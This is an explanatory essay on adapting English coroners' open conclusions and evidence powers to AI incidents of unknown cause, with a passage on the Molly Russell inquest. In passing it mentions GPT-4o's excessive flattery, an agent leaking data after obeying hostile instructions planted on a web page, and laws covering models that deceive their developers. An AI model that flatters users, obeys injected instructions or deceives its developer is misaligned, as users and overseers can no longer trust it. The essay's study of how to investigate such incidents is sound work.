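# Open conclusions and coroner-style investigators for AI incidents whose causes cannot be established

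## What are an open conclusion and a coroner, and why consider them for AI?

In the law of England and Wales, an open conclusion is a formal finding that there is too little evidence to say how a person died. A coroner, or a jury sitting with one, records it at the end of an inquest, the public hearing that establishes the facts of a death. AI systems now cause harm, or seem to, in ways that even their developers cannot always explain. The same arrangement might work for these incidents. An independent official would have legal power to find out what happened and could record that the cause remains unknown.

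Coroners are independent judges. According to *Annex 3* (2022), the British government's guidance on the office, they investigate deaths that may be violent or unnatural, deaths of unknown cause, and deaths in prison or other state detention. Only the coroner can authorise a post-mortem examination until they release the body. The inquest is narrower than a trial and has no parties or pleadings. Section 5 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 sets four questions (who the dead person was, and how, when and where they died) and forbids the coroner to give an opinion on almost anything else. "How" usually means only "by what means". An inquest cannot determine anyone's civil liability or a named person's criminal liability.

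The Ministry of Justice's *Coroners statistics 2025* (2026) reports that 147,814 deaths were reported to coroners in 2025 and 35,989 inquests were opened. Coroners and juries recorded 39,118 conclusions that year, and about 3% of them were open. That figure probably understates how often something important stays unknown, because narrative conclusions, which are short factual statements of how someone died, can also mention what the inquest failed to find out. Narrative conclusions are counted as "unclassified", a group that made up another 30% of conclusions.

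A coroner's "conclusion" is the entry that classifies the death, often in a word or two such as "accident" or "suicide". It used to be called a "verdict". *How coroners arrive at their conclusions*, by the law firm Hempsons, dates the change to 2013 and notes that the press still uses the older word. An open conclusion is final rather than pending, according to *Conclusions*, a chapter of guidance from the Chief Coroner, the judge who heads the coroner system.

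American medical examiners use the word "undetermined" instead. NIST's lexicon entry *manner of death* lists it as one of the five usual categories, with accident, homicide, natural and suicide, and adds that the classification implies no legal or judicial conclusion. British statisticians also use the word, but only for intent, which may be unknown even when the poison is known. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) counts deaths from injury or poisoning of undetermined intent as suicides for people aged 15 and over. An older government *Statistical update on suicide* explains that the ONS generally coded open verdicts this way, and that research suggested most of them were suicides. So a coroner can decline to call a death suicide while the national figures count it as one. "Undetermined finding" is a convenient general term for a formal finding that nobody could establish a cause, and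 "open conclusion" can then refer to the coroner's version.

### AI incidents and who can see what

An AI incident here means an event in which the operation of an AI system caused, or may have caused, harm. Some definitions leave out "may have caused". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, requires that an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, and the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" follows the same pattern. Read strictly, those definitions require someone to establish that the system led to the harm before the event counts as an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, requires only an alleged harm or near harm in which a system "is implicated". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced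 models, is broader in one respect, because it covers certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer, even when nobody has been harmed.

A coroner's duty begins with a suspicion, so an office modelled on the coroner's would need the looser wording. Near misses fit this model less well, because a coroner needs a death to investigate, while a safety investigator might learn a good deal from an agent that almost emptied a bank account.

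What an investigator can learn about an AI incident depends heavily on their access to the system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. A developer examining its own model has white-box access, which covers the training records and the model's internals. The internals are the weights, which are the numbers set during training, and the activations, which are the numbers the model computes while handling a particular input. A hospital that rents the model from that developer has grey-box access, meaning the logs, prompts and deployment records but nothing inside the model. A regulator holding a patient's screenshots of a chatbot has black-box access, which is inputs and outputs only. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call these positions idealised, since a real investigator may have the weights but not the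 training data, or have logs with the system prompt missing. They also treat the outside regulator as the typical black-box investigator, and an AI coroner with no special powers would presumably start with the same access.

### Five questions inside "what caused it?"

People who ask what caused an AI incident can be asking any of five questions. *Towards AI Forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2020) separates whether an AI system did it from why. Dehghantanha and Homayoun ask what the system did, why, and which part of the system or its supply chain contributed. Work on AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in the world) adds a question about training, and coroners' law adds one about the link to the harm.

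1. What happened? This is the sequence of events: what the system received, what it produced, which tools it used and what followed in the world. Good logs can answer it. Some of the evidence is short-lived, though, including the exact text in front of the model when it acted.

2. Which component failed: the model, the prompt, the retrieved data, a tool or a human? Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. They list five plausible culprits, among them a corrupted entry in the database it consults, a model update and a weak check on its power to move money. There may be more than one right answer. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give the case of an agent that leaks private data after reading hostile instructions on a web page, where both the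 page and the software that failed to filter it contributed.

3. Why did the model act as it did? Even when the fault clearly lies in the model, it remains to say what in its processing led from that input to that action. Ezell and colleagues look for errors in how the agent observed its situation, understood it, chose what to do or carried out the choice. An agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, can help, but it may not report everything that drove the action.

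4. What in training produced that tendency? In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and the model became excessively flattering. As Ezell and colleagues recount, OpenAI offered a hypothesis: several changes that had each looked beneficial alone "may have played a part" in combination. OpenAI had every record there was, and its answer was still a "may have".

5. Did the action cause the harm? A system can behave badly and make no difference to the outcome. Coroners have a settled test for this, which the Chief Coroner puts as whether the conduct probably contributed to the death in a more than minimal way.

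An invented case shows how these differ. A medical practice uses an AI agent, built on a rented model, to prepare repeat prescriptions. The dose in a hospital letter is 3 mg a day of warfarin, a blood thinner, but the agent writes 6 mg. A pharmacist approves the prescription in four seconds. Nine days later, the 81-year-old patient dies of a bleed in the brain.

The practice's logs answer question 1. The letter was correct, the prompt was ordinary and the prescribing software sent on exactly what it received, so the answer to question 2 is that the model got the dose wrong and the human check missed it. Blood taken on admission to hospital was clotting far too slowly, and the pathologist thinks the overdose probably contributed to the death, which answers question 5. The investigation stalls at question 3, because nobody can say why the dose was 6 mg on the day. The agent wrote only one line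 of reasoning, that it had updated the dose from the letter, and when the developer runs the same case 200 times, the dose is 3 mg every time. Investigators can hardly begin on question 4, since it is not clear that there is any tendency to explain.

Suppose instead that the model writes 6 mg in 190 of the 200 runs, and the developer traces this to a batch of mislabelled training examples. Suppose also that the patient fell downstairs that morning and nobody took a blood sample. Questions 3 and 4 now have reasonable answers, but question 5 stays open.

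An ordinary coroner would have little trouble with the first version. The means of death is known, the conclusion might be accident or a short narrative, and questions 3 and 4 would barely come up. In a coroner's usual work, question 3 is probably most like asking whether someone who may have died by suicide intended to die, which can be unclear even when it is clear what they did. The comparison is loose, because courts have long practice in inferring what a person intended, and question 3 can be asked of a model without assuming that it intends anything.

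Calling the whole prescription incident "undetermined" would also be wrong, because three of the five questions have answers. An undetermined finding for AI would have to specify which question it leaves open. The coroner's form already partly requires this, because even with an open conclusion, the coroner must set out how the person died as far as the evidence allows.

### The finding and the investigator

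AI incident investigations could borrow two things from coroners, either of which could be adopted without the other. The first is the open conclusion, a recognised way to record that a cause could not be established after a proper search. The second is an investigator who is independent of the companies involved and has legal power to order examinations and obtain records.

Someone might want the finding alone because it is easy to adopt. A company, a hospital or an incident database could add "undetermined" to its forms without waiting for a legislature. One of the database classification schemes that Sidhu and colleagues describe already does something faintly similar, marking each technical cause as "known" or "potential". But there is also some pressure to name a cause. Ezell and colleagues point out that a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for "root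 cause analysis" of serious incidents, while the EU had not yet described how to do one. People who must enter a root cause on a form will tend to enter one, whether or not anybody knows it. And if the finding were adopted on its own, a company could declare its own incident undetermined after a search that it designed and ran, and outsiders would have no way to tell whether anyone had pressed hard enough for an answer.

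Others favor an investigator without the open conclusion because they suspect that most AI incidents can be explained once somebody can demand the logs, and they think a formal "undetermined" would encourage people to stop looking. Air accident investigators can already compel evidence without being coroners. Another reason to doubt the open conclusion is its finality. The Chief Coroner tells coroners that it does not mean anyone will revisit the case if new evidence appears. That makes some sense for a body, which decays, but a developer can keep a model's weights for years while the tools for examining them improve. A final "undetermined" may therefore suit questions 3 and 4 badly.

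The argument for adopting both open conclusions and coroners is that each supports the other. A coroner's open conclusion is credible largely because the coroner had the power to order a post-mortem and call witnesses. In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI was the investigator, the witness and the owner of the evidence. Its hypothesis may well have been right, but no independent finding supported it.

Nobody appears to have made a substantial proposal for an "AI coroner" or an "AI inquest" under either name, though some proposals borrow parts of the idea. The closest in spirit to the coroner's office came from a writer for Legal Cheek, a British legal news site, who suggested reviving the deodand for algorithms. A deodand was an object that the law confiscated because it had caused a death, and medieval coroners had a duty to look for such objects. The suggestion would treat the algorithm as a defendant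 rather than as something to investigate.

Two other proposals borrow terms from the examination of the dead but not a coroner's legal powers. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) adapts the hospital meeting at which doctors review deaths and complications into a blameless review of errors and near misses involving clinical AI. The minimum record includes the input, the output, the output that would have been safe and the action that staff took. The review stays inside the institution and does not cover patients who consult a chatbot at home. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) urges insurers to encourage or provide "a proper autopsy" when an agent causes a loss, from reconstructing its tool calls to examining the model's internals. An insurer could presumably make cooperation a condition of paying a claim, but this would give it leverage only over its own policyholders.

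People who want a public investigator for AI incidents have mostly looked to aviation as a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents and issue safety recommendations. The Aspen Policy Academy, a nonpartisan training programme, has drafted an investigation framework for Utah, and StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* compares AI incidents to air crashes.

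Coroners will also have to deal with AI in their existing work. The law firm Hill Dickinson, in *AI in healthcare and implications for inquests* (2026), expects inquests to involve more AI-influenced decisions as hospitals adopt AI for triage and diagnosis, and thinks coroners may need expert witnesses to interpret black-box systems. In those cases, the AI system is one piece of evidence about a person's death. Coroners have no jurisdiction over an incident in which an AI agent empties a pension fund or wipes a company's records but nobody dies.

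## When does a coroner record an open conclusion?

A coroner records an open conclusion when the evidence does not make any other conclusion more likely than not. By then the coroner has had to work through a set form in a set order, writing down what they know about the death and what they don't.

### The form and the three stages

The form is the Record of Inquest. The Chief Coroner describes its five parts:

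1. The dead person's name. If nobody knows it, the coroner can write "unascertained" or "unknown".
2. The medical cause of death. A pathologist usually proposes one, but the coroner or jury decides, and can reject the proposal if the rest of the evidence suggests something else.
3. How, when and where the person died.
4. The conclusion.
5. Details for the register of deaths, such as the person's date of birth, occupation and address.

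Uncertainty in one part need not spread to the others. A coroner may know exactly how an unidentified man died.

The coroner describes the death in Part 3 of the form and classifies it in Part 4. In one of the Chief Coroner's examples, Part 3 is "from trauma consistent with an un-witnessed fall downstairs" and Part 4 is "accident". Coroners may use their own words in Part 4, but the Chief Coroner prefers a "short-form" conclusion, a standard label that the public can understand and statisticians can count. Hill Dickinson's *Coroners Statistics 2024* lists the nine on the form: accident or misadventure, alcohol or drug related, industrial disease, lawful or unlawful killing, natural causes, open, road traffic collision, stillbirth and suicide.

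The coroner reaches the conclusion in Part 4 in three stages. First, they find the facts. For the fall downstairs, they might find that the man was alone in the house, that the stair carpet was loose and that a neighbour heard a crash at eleven at night. Where witnesses disagree, the coroner should usually explain why they believed one and not another. Second, they use those facts to write a short answer to "how" in Part 3. Third, they record a conclusion, which must follow from the first two stages. If the coroner found that nobody could tell whether the man fell or someone pushed him, they could not write "accident". A jury goes through the same stages, but normally publishes only the facts recorded on the form.

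Once the coroner signs the form, the investigation is over and they have no power to hear further evidence. They can still send a prevention of future deaths report to a body that could reduce a risk of further deaths.

### How sure the coroner has to be

Coroners find facts on the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not. Until 2020, they needed the criminal standard of proof, beyond reasonable doubt, for suicide and unlawful killing. The Supreme Court ended that in Maughan, and the lower standard now applies to every finding and conclusion. The Chief Coroner prefers to call the standard a "level of confidence", because nobody at an inquest has to prove or disprove a case.

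*Coronial Practice, Indigeneity and Suicide*, an Australian study, found that coroners varied considerably in how they interpreted this test. One said that proof beyond reasonable doubt was not hard at all, but that "what's really quite hard is balance of probabilities".

The test can leave a gap when a death may have been suicide. To record suicide, the coroner must find that the person probably died from their own deliberate act and probably intended to die. Suppose a man clearly took an overdose, but it is unclear whether he meant it to kill him. The coroner cannot record suicide, and can record accident only if he probably did not intend to die. They can write a narrative saying that it was impossible to tell what he intended, or record an open conclusion if nothing else fits.

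To count as a cause, an event must have made a "more than minimal" contribution to the death. In Tainton, a 2016 case about a death in prison, the High Court warned against confusing this threshold with how sure the coroner must be. If there is a 70% chance that a drug error contributed modestly to a death from pneumonia, the error counts as a cause, even though the pneumonia contributed more. The error does not count if there is a 40% chance that it was the main cause and a 60% chance that it had no effect.

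Before deciding what is probable, the coroner has to decide which conclusions are available at all. Lawyers call the test for this "Galbraith plus", after a criminal case about when a judge should stop a weak prosecution, and it has two limbs:

- Is there evidence on which a properly directed jury could reach this conclusion?
- Would it be safe for the jury to reach it on that evidence?

The second limb matters when some evidence supports a conclusion but the evidence as a whole points overwhelmingly the other way. Coroners cannot use this limb to remove a conclusion just because they disagree with it, however strongly. Families and organisations involved in the inquest can argue about which conclusions are available, because that is a question of law, but they may not address the coroner or jury on the facts.

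A jury can still reject a conclusion that passes this test. There may be enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find suicide, but the jury hearing the case may think suicide less likely than not. If it thinks the same of every other available conclusion, it records an open conclusion.

### A last resort, and a final one

The Chief Coroner's guidance states that open conclusions "are to be discouraged, save where strictly necessary." A coroner should consider one only when they cannot establish any other conclusion. This includes being unable to choose between two competing explanations, a point the guidance takes from the 1998 case Tabarn. A coroner should not record an open conclusion to spare a family when the evidence of suicide is clear.

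An open conclusion is the only one that does not require the coroner to have any level of confidence about what happened. It is still a finding that the evidence is insufficient, so a jury must not use it to settle a disagreement. Jurors may split between accident and suicide without any of them thinking the evidence is insufficient. The coroner should explain this to them and tell them that nobody will criticise them for an open conclusion or think they have failed in their duty.

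So coroners are told that open conclusions are undesirable, while jurors are told that there is nothing wrong with them. Both messages seem necessary, because jurors who were embarrassed to say "we don't know" might guess, and coroners who were too comfortable saying it might stop looking too early. An AI investigator would probably be tempted both to guess and to stop too early.

The coroner must still complete Part 3, and can add a few words to the conclusion. If someone drowned, for instance, the coroner might add that it was impossible to find out how they got into the water.

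An open conclusion is final, so the coroner cannot simply return to it if new evidence turns up. In Guidance No. 17, the Chief Coroner explains that nobody can revisit an open conclusion without the intervention of the High Court. The main route is section 13 of the Coroners Act 1988, which remains in force although the 2009 Act replaced most of the older law. Someone who wants a fresh inquest must first get permission from the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, and then persuade the High Court that another investigation is necessary or desirable in the interests of justice. The grounds include fraud, rejected evidence, irregular proceedings, an insufficient inquiry and the discovery of new facts. If the court agrees, it can quash the original findings and order a new investigation by the same coroner or a different one.

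This route is equally available after a conclusion of accident or suicide, so an open conclusion is no easier to reopen than any other.

The death of the Italian banker Roberto Calvi is a well-known example of both a fresh inquest and an open verdict, although it came before the 1988 Act. In June 1982 Calvi was found hanging from scaffolding under Blackfriars Bridge in London, with bricks in his clothes. An inquest jury returned a verdict of suicide that July. The High Court quashed it the following year, and a second jury returned an open verdict. The physical cause of death was fairly clear, but the jury could not say whether Calvi had killed himself or someone else had killed him. Italian prosecutors later put five people on trial for his murder, and a court in Rome acquitted them all in 2007.

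New facts are a ground for a fresh inquest, and a similar rule for AI could allow investigators to re-examine stored model weights. But few re-examinations would happen if each one needed approval from the Attorney General and the High Court.

### Three explanations, none of them probable

Suppose a woman dies after falling from a cliff path and nobody saw her fall. The coroner thinks there is a 45% chance that she slipped, a 35% chance that she jumped, intending to die, and a 20% chance that someone pushed her. Coroners don't write down percentages, but using them here makes the logic easier to see.

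Accident is the most likely explanation, but the coroner cannot record it because it is more likely than not that something else happened. Suicide and unlawful killing are even less likely, so the coroner records an open conclusion.

The coroner could still record in Part 3 that she died of injuries from the fall and that probably no other person was involved, since there is an 80% chance that she either slipped or jumped. Her family and the police would both want to know that.

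The same numbers could apply to different explanations, with a 45% chance that she slipped on wet grass, a 35% chance that the edge gave way beneath her and a 20% chance that she jumped. The coroner still cannot say exactly what happened, but slipping and a collapsing edge are both accidents. Together they come to 80%, so the coroner records "accident".

Coroners' law already allows something very similar for industrial disease. Suppose a man who worked with asbestos at three firms dies of a lung disease caused by it, and the chances that each firm was the source are 45%, 35% and 20%. The coroner can record "industrial disease" without naming the firm, as long as the evidence satisfies them that it was one of the three. To name the firm, they need evidence that identifies it.

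Adding probabilities like this works only if the explanations exclude one another, and it can mislead even then. In the first version of the cliff case, it is 80% likely that nobody else was involved, and 65% likely that the woman did not take her own life, which covers both slipping and being pushed. Each finding passes the test, but anyone who reads the two together will infer that she slipped, which the coroner thinks is only 45% likely. A coroner should therefore check what broad findings imply together before recording every one that passes.

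The conclusion also depends on how finely the investigator divides the explanations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagined an AI financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. Suppose there is a 45% chance that the cause was a corrupted database entry, a 35% chance that it was a model update and a 20% chance that it was an instruction from the client's own staff. No single cause is more likely than not, but if one company supplied both the database and the model, an investigator could find that the fault probably lay in that company's product. That finding would help to decide who should keep investigating, but an engineer would still not know what to fix.

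Coroners have a standard list of conclusions, which largely settles how broad each category is. AI investigators have no such list, and whoever wrote one would have a lot of influence over how many incidents were left undetermined, because narrower categories make it harder to show that any one of them is more than 50% likely.

### Narratives and possible causes

A coroner who cannot settle on a short-form conclusion can write a narrative conclusion instead. The Chief Coroner's guidance is that this is sometimes better than an open conclusion, because the coroner can set out which findings they make and which they do not. In the cliff case, a narrative might read: "She died of injuries from a fall from the cliff path. Probably no one else was involved. The evidence does not show whether she fell by accident or intended to die."

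An open conclusion with a full Part 3 could contain nearly the same words as a narrative conclusion. The Chief Coroner calls the sharp distinction between short-form and narrative conclusions "somewhat artificial", and coroners can combine the two. The courts want narratives kept short, and a sentence or two is usually enough.

For AI incidents, a narrative conclusion may be more useful than the single word "open", which would leave out most of the findings. In the prescription case, an investigator could write a short narrative stating that the model wrote the wrong dose, that the dose probably contributed to the death, and that nobody could establish why the model wrote it.

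A coroner normally records only the causes that probably contributed to a death. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life, requires the state to investigate certain deaths for which it may bear some responsibility, such as many deaths in prison. In these inquests, "how" the person died means "by what means and in what circumstances". The Court of Appeal established in Lewis (2009) that the coroner may then include possible causes as well as probable ones. The coroner has no duty to include a possible cause, and the possibility must be more than speculation.

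The High Court took this further in Tainton, where it was admitted that prison health staff had failed to refer a prisoner for treatment soon enough. The evidence did not show that the delay had probably contributed to his death, so the court agreed that the coroner was right not to let the jury find that it had. But it also held that the Record of Inquest should have mentioned the failure, because the account of the death was incomplete without it. In such cases, the Chief Coroner now advises coroners to have the jury briefly record the failure in Part 3 and add that it may have contributed to the death, but that the evidence does not establish that it probably did.

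Even a failure that made no difference can sometimes go on the record. In the Chief Coroner's example, prison staff miss three hours of hourly checks on a prisoner, but the pathology evidence shows that the prisoner probably died before the first missed check was due. The jury may record the missed checks if the account needs them, but must also record that they did not affect the outcome. The High Court has since relaxed the duty a little, deciding in Smith (2020) that a coroner sitting alone who has already announced such shortcomings in public need not repeat them on the form.

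A power to record possible causes, like the one in Lewis, seems to suit many AI incidents. For example, OpenAI said only that one factor "may have played a part" in GPT-4o's flattery. An investigator limited to probable causes would have to omit or overstate that explanation. An investigator with the wider power could record it and clearly label it as a possible cause, though companies and journalists might drop the label.

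### How often, and how consistently

In 2025, 3% of conclusions were open, or roughly 1,200. Because the percentage is rounded, the true number could be between about 980 and 1,370. According to *Coroners statistics 2025*, the share was 5% in 2015, and the number of open conclusions fell by 5% between 2024 and 2025.

Part of the decline in open conclusions may be due to narrative conclusions. The "unclassified" group, which includes them, grew by 8% in 2025 to 11,686. Maughan may also have led coroners to record suicide in some cases that would once have received an open conclusion. The share of conclusions recorded as suicide has stayed broadly constant for eight years, but that doesn't rule out an effect, because the lower courts had already adopted the new standard in 2018. The national totals cannot show how much either change contributed.

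The outcome also depends on who the coroner is. Maxwell Mclean, a former head of homicide investigation for West Yorkshire Police, gave coroners three invented deaths and asked for their conclusions. He published the results in a pathology journal as *Contradictory coroners?* (2017), and the full counts are in his doctoral thesis, *The Coroner in England and Wales* (2015).

The coroners worked online. For each death they saw nine closed boxes, with titles such as "cause of death" and "medical history", and could open them in any order while the software kept track. They then typed a conclusion, rated the difficulty from one to five and listed any alternatives. The cases were:

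- A 61-year-old woman died of pneumonia four days after a hip operation for severe arthritis. Her family was worried about her care, but there was no evidence of mismanagement after the operation.
- An 84-year-old woman with osteoporosis died of pneumonia three days after going into hospital with a broken hip. She had fallen at home.
- A 38-year-old man died at home of cirrhosis of the liver. He had hepatitis B, which he had probably caught from injecting drugs in the past.

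| Conclusion | Hip operation | Fall at home | Cirrhosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | 22 | 9 | 7 |
| Natural causes | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Accident | 0 | 13 | 2 |
| Misadventure | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Drug related | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Dependent abuse of drugs | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| No inquest needed | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Open | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Too little information, or unclear answer | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **35** | **34** | **32** |

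Excluding the last row, the coroners reached four different outcomes in each of the first two cases and eight in the third. They opened the boxes in similar ways and mostly agreed on which information mattered. They also did not find the decisions especially hard, rating the first two cases about two out of five for difficulty on average.

Only one of the 101 answers was "open". This is most surprising in the second case, where many of the coroners recognised that it was unclear whether the woman fell and broke her hip or her weakened hip broke and made her fall. Thirteen coroners chose accident, nine chose natural causes, and another nine wrote a narrative, some to explain the difficulty. Nobody's first choice was an open conclusion. Coroners may be following the instruction to avoid one, or they may prefer to give an answer.

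It is impossible to know how many of the study's participants were senior coroners, or whether those who took part were typical. According to the thesis, Mclean wanted senior coroners, but the Coroners' Society sent the link to more than 400 people who held any coroner's post, and the answers were anonymous. Fifty-eight people opened the survey and 35 completed at least the first case. The university's press release, which Lab Manager published as *Coroners Unable to Agree on What Caused a Person's Death*, reported instead that Mclean invited all 96 senior coroners.

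The press release's headline also exaggerates. The coroners all received the medical cause of death as part of the case, and they disagreed mostly about how to classify the death. A coroner who wrote "misadventure" after the hip operation and one who wrote a narrative about complications of surgery may have believed the same thing about what happened.

The disagreement probably extends beyond the experiment. Mclean also looked at real verdicts in 112 coroner areas between 2001 and 2011, and found that areas with a larger share of natural causes verdicts tended to have a smaller share of accidental death verdicts. This is partly because the shares have to add up to 100%, but it was the strongest such relationship between any two verdicts. It fits the idea that some coroners call a death natural when others would call it an accident.

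The respondents also could not ask for more evidence before deciding, as a coroner can in a real inquest. In the first case, 17 of the 35 wanted more detail about the woman's care after the operation. The one coroner who chose an open conclusion for the man with cirrhosis wanted blood and urine tests, his full medical and drug-service records, and conversations with the last person to see him alive and the person who found him.

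## What evidence can a coroner compel, including from technology companies?

In a real inquest, the coroner who wanted more evidence about the man with cirrhosis could have demanded most of it, because English law gives coroners broad powers to collect evidence. But the penalties for not complying are small, and coroners have had trouble using these powers on technology companies.

### What starts an investigation

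Under section 1 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, a senior coroner who learns of a body in their area must investigate if they have "reason to suspect" one of the kinds of death that coroners deal with. They don't need proof, and they can make enquiries first to decide whether the duty applies. If fire or the sea has destroyed the body, the Chief Coroner can still order an investigation.

A death involving AI would often have to qualify as "unnatural" for a coroner to investigate it. The Court of Appeal decided in Touche (2001) that even a death from natural causes can be unnatural if it was wholly unexpected and would not have happened without some culpable human failure. Laura Touche died of a brain haemorrhage after giving birth in a hospital that had not monitored her blood pressure properly. If an AI triage tool told a woman with the same condition to stay at home and she died, a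 coroner might have to decide whether the software's mistake was enough or whether a person must have failed too. In practice, somebody will usually have chosen the software or been supposed to check it.

### Examinations and notices

Under section 14 of the Act, a coroner can ask a doctor to carry out a post-mortem and can specify what kind. They can do this even before they know whether they have a duty to investigate. The Chief Coroner can approve people who are not doctors to carry out particular kinds of examination.

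Section 14 also covers conflicts of interest. If someone tells the coroner that a doctor's negligent treatment caused the death, that doctor must not carry out the post-mortem or help with it, but has a right to be represented there. The same rule would make sense for tests on an AI model. In the invented prescription case, the developer ran its own model 200 times and reported that the dose came out right every time. Under a rule like section 14's, someone else would have run the tests while the developer's representative watched.

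For evidence other than the body, coroners send written notices under Schedule 5 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009. They can require a person or company to:

- give evidence at the inquest
- provide a written statement about any matter that the notice specifies
- produce relevant documents
- produce any other relevant thing "for inspection, examination or testing"

A coroner can demand only documents or things that the recipient has or has a right to possess. The recipient can object that they are unable to comply or that the demand is unreasonable. The coroner rules on the objection. When deciding whether a demand is unreasonable, the coroner must consider the public interest in getting the information and how important it is likely to be. Recipients can withhold anything they could withhold from a civil court, such as confidential legal advice.

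A general duty of confidentiality gives less protection. In *Binding the Crown*, Machover describes how HMRC, the British tax authority, challenged a notice from the Liverpool coroner. The High Court confirmed that Crown officers must produce documents for a coroner even when a statute requires them to keep information confidential.

According to vLex's *Coronial Castigation*, coroners can use these notices to get documents and items that already exist. A coroner could therefore require an AI company to hand over the tests it had run and to answer questions about them in a statement. It is much less clear that a coroner could order the company to run 200 new tests. The coroner's own expert might be able to run them if the company were required to hand over something to test.

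The Act also includes stronger powers that coroners cannot yet use. With the Chief Coroner's authorisation, a coroner would be able to enter and search premises, seize evidence and copy electronic information "accessible from" the site. This could matter a great deal if a company's London staff could log in to servers abroad. But the official text of Schedule 5 still marked these powers as "prospective" in 2026, seventeen years after Parliament passed the Act. A coroner who suspects that a company is hiding something can send it another notice or turn to the police, who generally need to be investigating a crime before they can search.

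### What happens to people who refuse

Schedule 6 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 allows a coroner to fine someone up to £1,000 for ignoring a notice without a reasonable excuse. vLex reported two such fines within two months, one for an NHS trust and one for the clinical lead of a therapeutic community. The fine and the publicity would worry most doctors, but a large technology company could pay £1,000 every day with little effect on its finances.

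Tampering with evidence is a more serious offence, with a maximum penalty of 51 weeks in prison and a fine. It covers distorting evidence, stopping it from reaching the coroner, and concealing or destroying a document knowing that the coroner would probably want it. A prosecution needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. Destroying a document can be an offence even before the coroner asks for it, but the offence requires intent, so it would not cover a company whose software automatically deleted a dead person's account after a year of inactivity.

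### Independence and liability

Coroners can press powerful organisations partly because those organisations have no say in appointing or removing them. Local councils appoint and pay coroners, but the Lord Chancellor and the Chief Coroner must consent to each appointment. Only the Lord Chancellor can remove a coroner, for incapacity or misbehaviour and with the Lord Chief Justice's agreement. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, all new coroners must be lawyers. However, coroners depend on pathologists, police officers and expert witnesses for technical matters.

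Section 10(2) of the Act forbids coroners from settling questions of liability, or even using wording that appears to settle them. In the prescription case, the coroner could record that the agent made a mistake and that this contributed to the woman's death, but not that the developer was negligent in releasing the model.

The rule on criminal liability is narrower than the rule on civil liability because it covers only named people. A jury can therefore find that someone was unlawfully killed, as long as it doesn't name the killer. Lawyers disagree about whether a jury can also do this when the crime is gross negligence manslaughter or corporate homicide, which both involve breaching a duty of care, but the Chief Coroner thinks it can.

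The Chief Coroner adds that jurors often need to be satisfied that one identified person was responsible for the acts, even though the record won't include that person's name. That could make it very hard for jurors to reach a conclusion of unlawful killing when an AI agent caused the death. A dozen people might each have been slightly careless without any of them doing enough to be guilty of manslaughter.

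Section 10(2) doesn't stop families from using evidence from the hearing in a later civil claim, so a company's lawyers have a reason to resist disclosing it. Accident investigators can promise companies more protection, since the law safeguards some of the recordings they collect.

### Reports to prevent future deaths

Prevention of future deaths reports are an exception to the rule against giving opinions. If anything in the investigation suggests a risk of further deaths, and the coroner thinks somebody should act on it, the coroner must report the matter to a person or organisation that may have the power to act.

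The recipient must reply within 56 days, unless the coroner allows longer. The reply must describe what the recipient has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why they propose to do nothing. The coroner cannot make anyone act, and there is no fine for failing to reply, although the Chief Coroner has begun to publish the names of recipients who don't reply.

Georgia Richards, an epidemiologist, created the Preventable Deaths Tracker to collect these reports and the replies to them. *Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines* (France, Richards and colleagues, 2023) covers 704 reports from roughly a decade. Coroners should have received 1,245 replies, but 630 (51%) were missing from the judiciary's website. Some of these may have been sent but never published, so the true non-response rate was probably lower.

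A coroner can make a report after an open conclusion, because Schedule 5 refers to "anything revealed by the investigation" and does not mention the conclusion. The danger does not have to have caused the death under investigation. In the prescription case, a coroner might never learn why the agent wrote the wrong dose, but could still write to the medical practice about a pharmacist who approved prescriptions in four seconds.

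This may be one of the more useful things to borrow for AI, because people can often fix a weak safeguard without knowing why the model failed. But the risk has to be one of death, so an agent that kept emptying people's bank accounts would not qualify.

### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell was 14 when she died in November 2017. Her family found out afterwards that she had been looking at material about depression, self-harm and suicide on social media. Andrew Walker, the senior coroner for north London, had to establish what she had seen, how it had reached her and whether it had contributed to her death. Companies based in California held much of the evidence.

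The inquest ended on 30 September 2022, almost five years after Molly died, and getting data from the companies took much of that time. The data was detailed enough to show that, in her last six months, Molly had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, of which about 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide.

Walker also had executives from two companies come to London to answer questions. Elizabeth Lagone of Meta, which owns Instagram, defended many of the posts as people expressing themselves. Judson Hoffman of Pinterest accepted that the site had not been safe when Molly used it, and apologised. A child psychiatrist reviewed the material and testified about its likely effect on her.

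Walker decided it would not be safe to record Molly's death as suicide. In a narrative conclusion, he found that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He also found that the platforms' algorithms had shown her some of the material without her asking for it, and that what she saw had probably contributed to her death in a more than minimal way.

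The inquest used the posts, the dates and the companies' own witnesses to establish what the recommendation systems had done and link it to the harm. Nobody had to explain why a system had recommended one post rather than another. A coroner investigating a chatbot might be able to establish as much from the conversations and a company witness who could answer questions about them.

Two weeks later Walker sent a prevention of future deaths report to the government and the companies. He raised the lack of age checks and the use of algorithms to supply content, and suggested that the government consider an independent regulator. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act the following year. The bill was already before Parliament when the inquest began, so it's hard to say how much difference the report made.

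### Asking Ofcom for help

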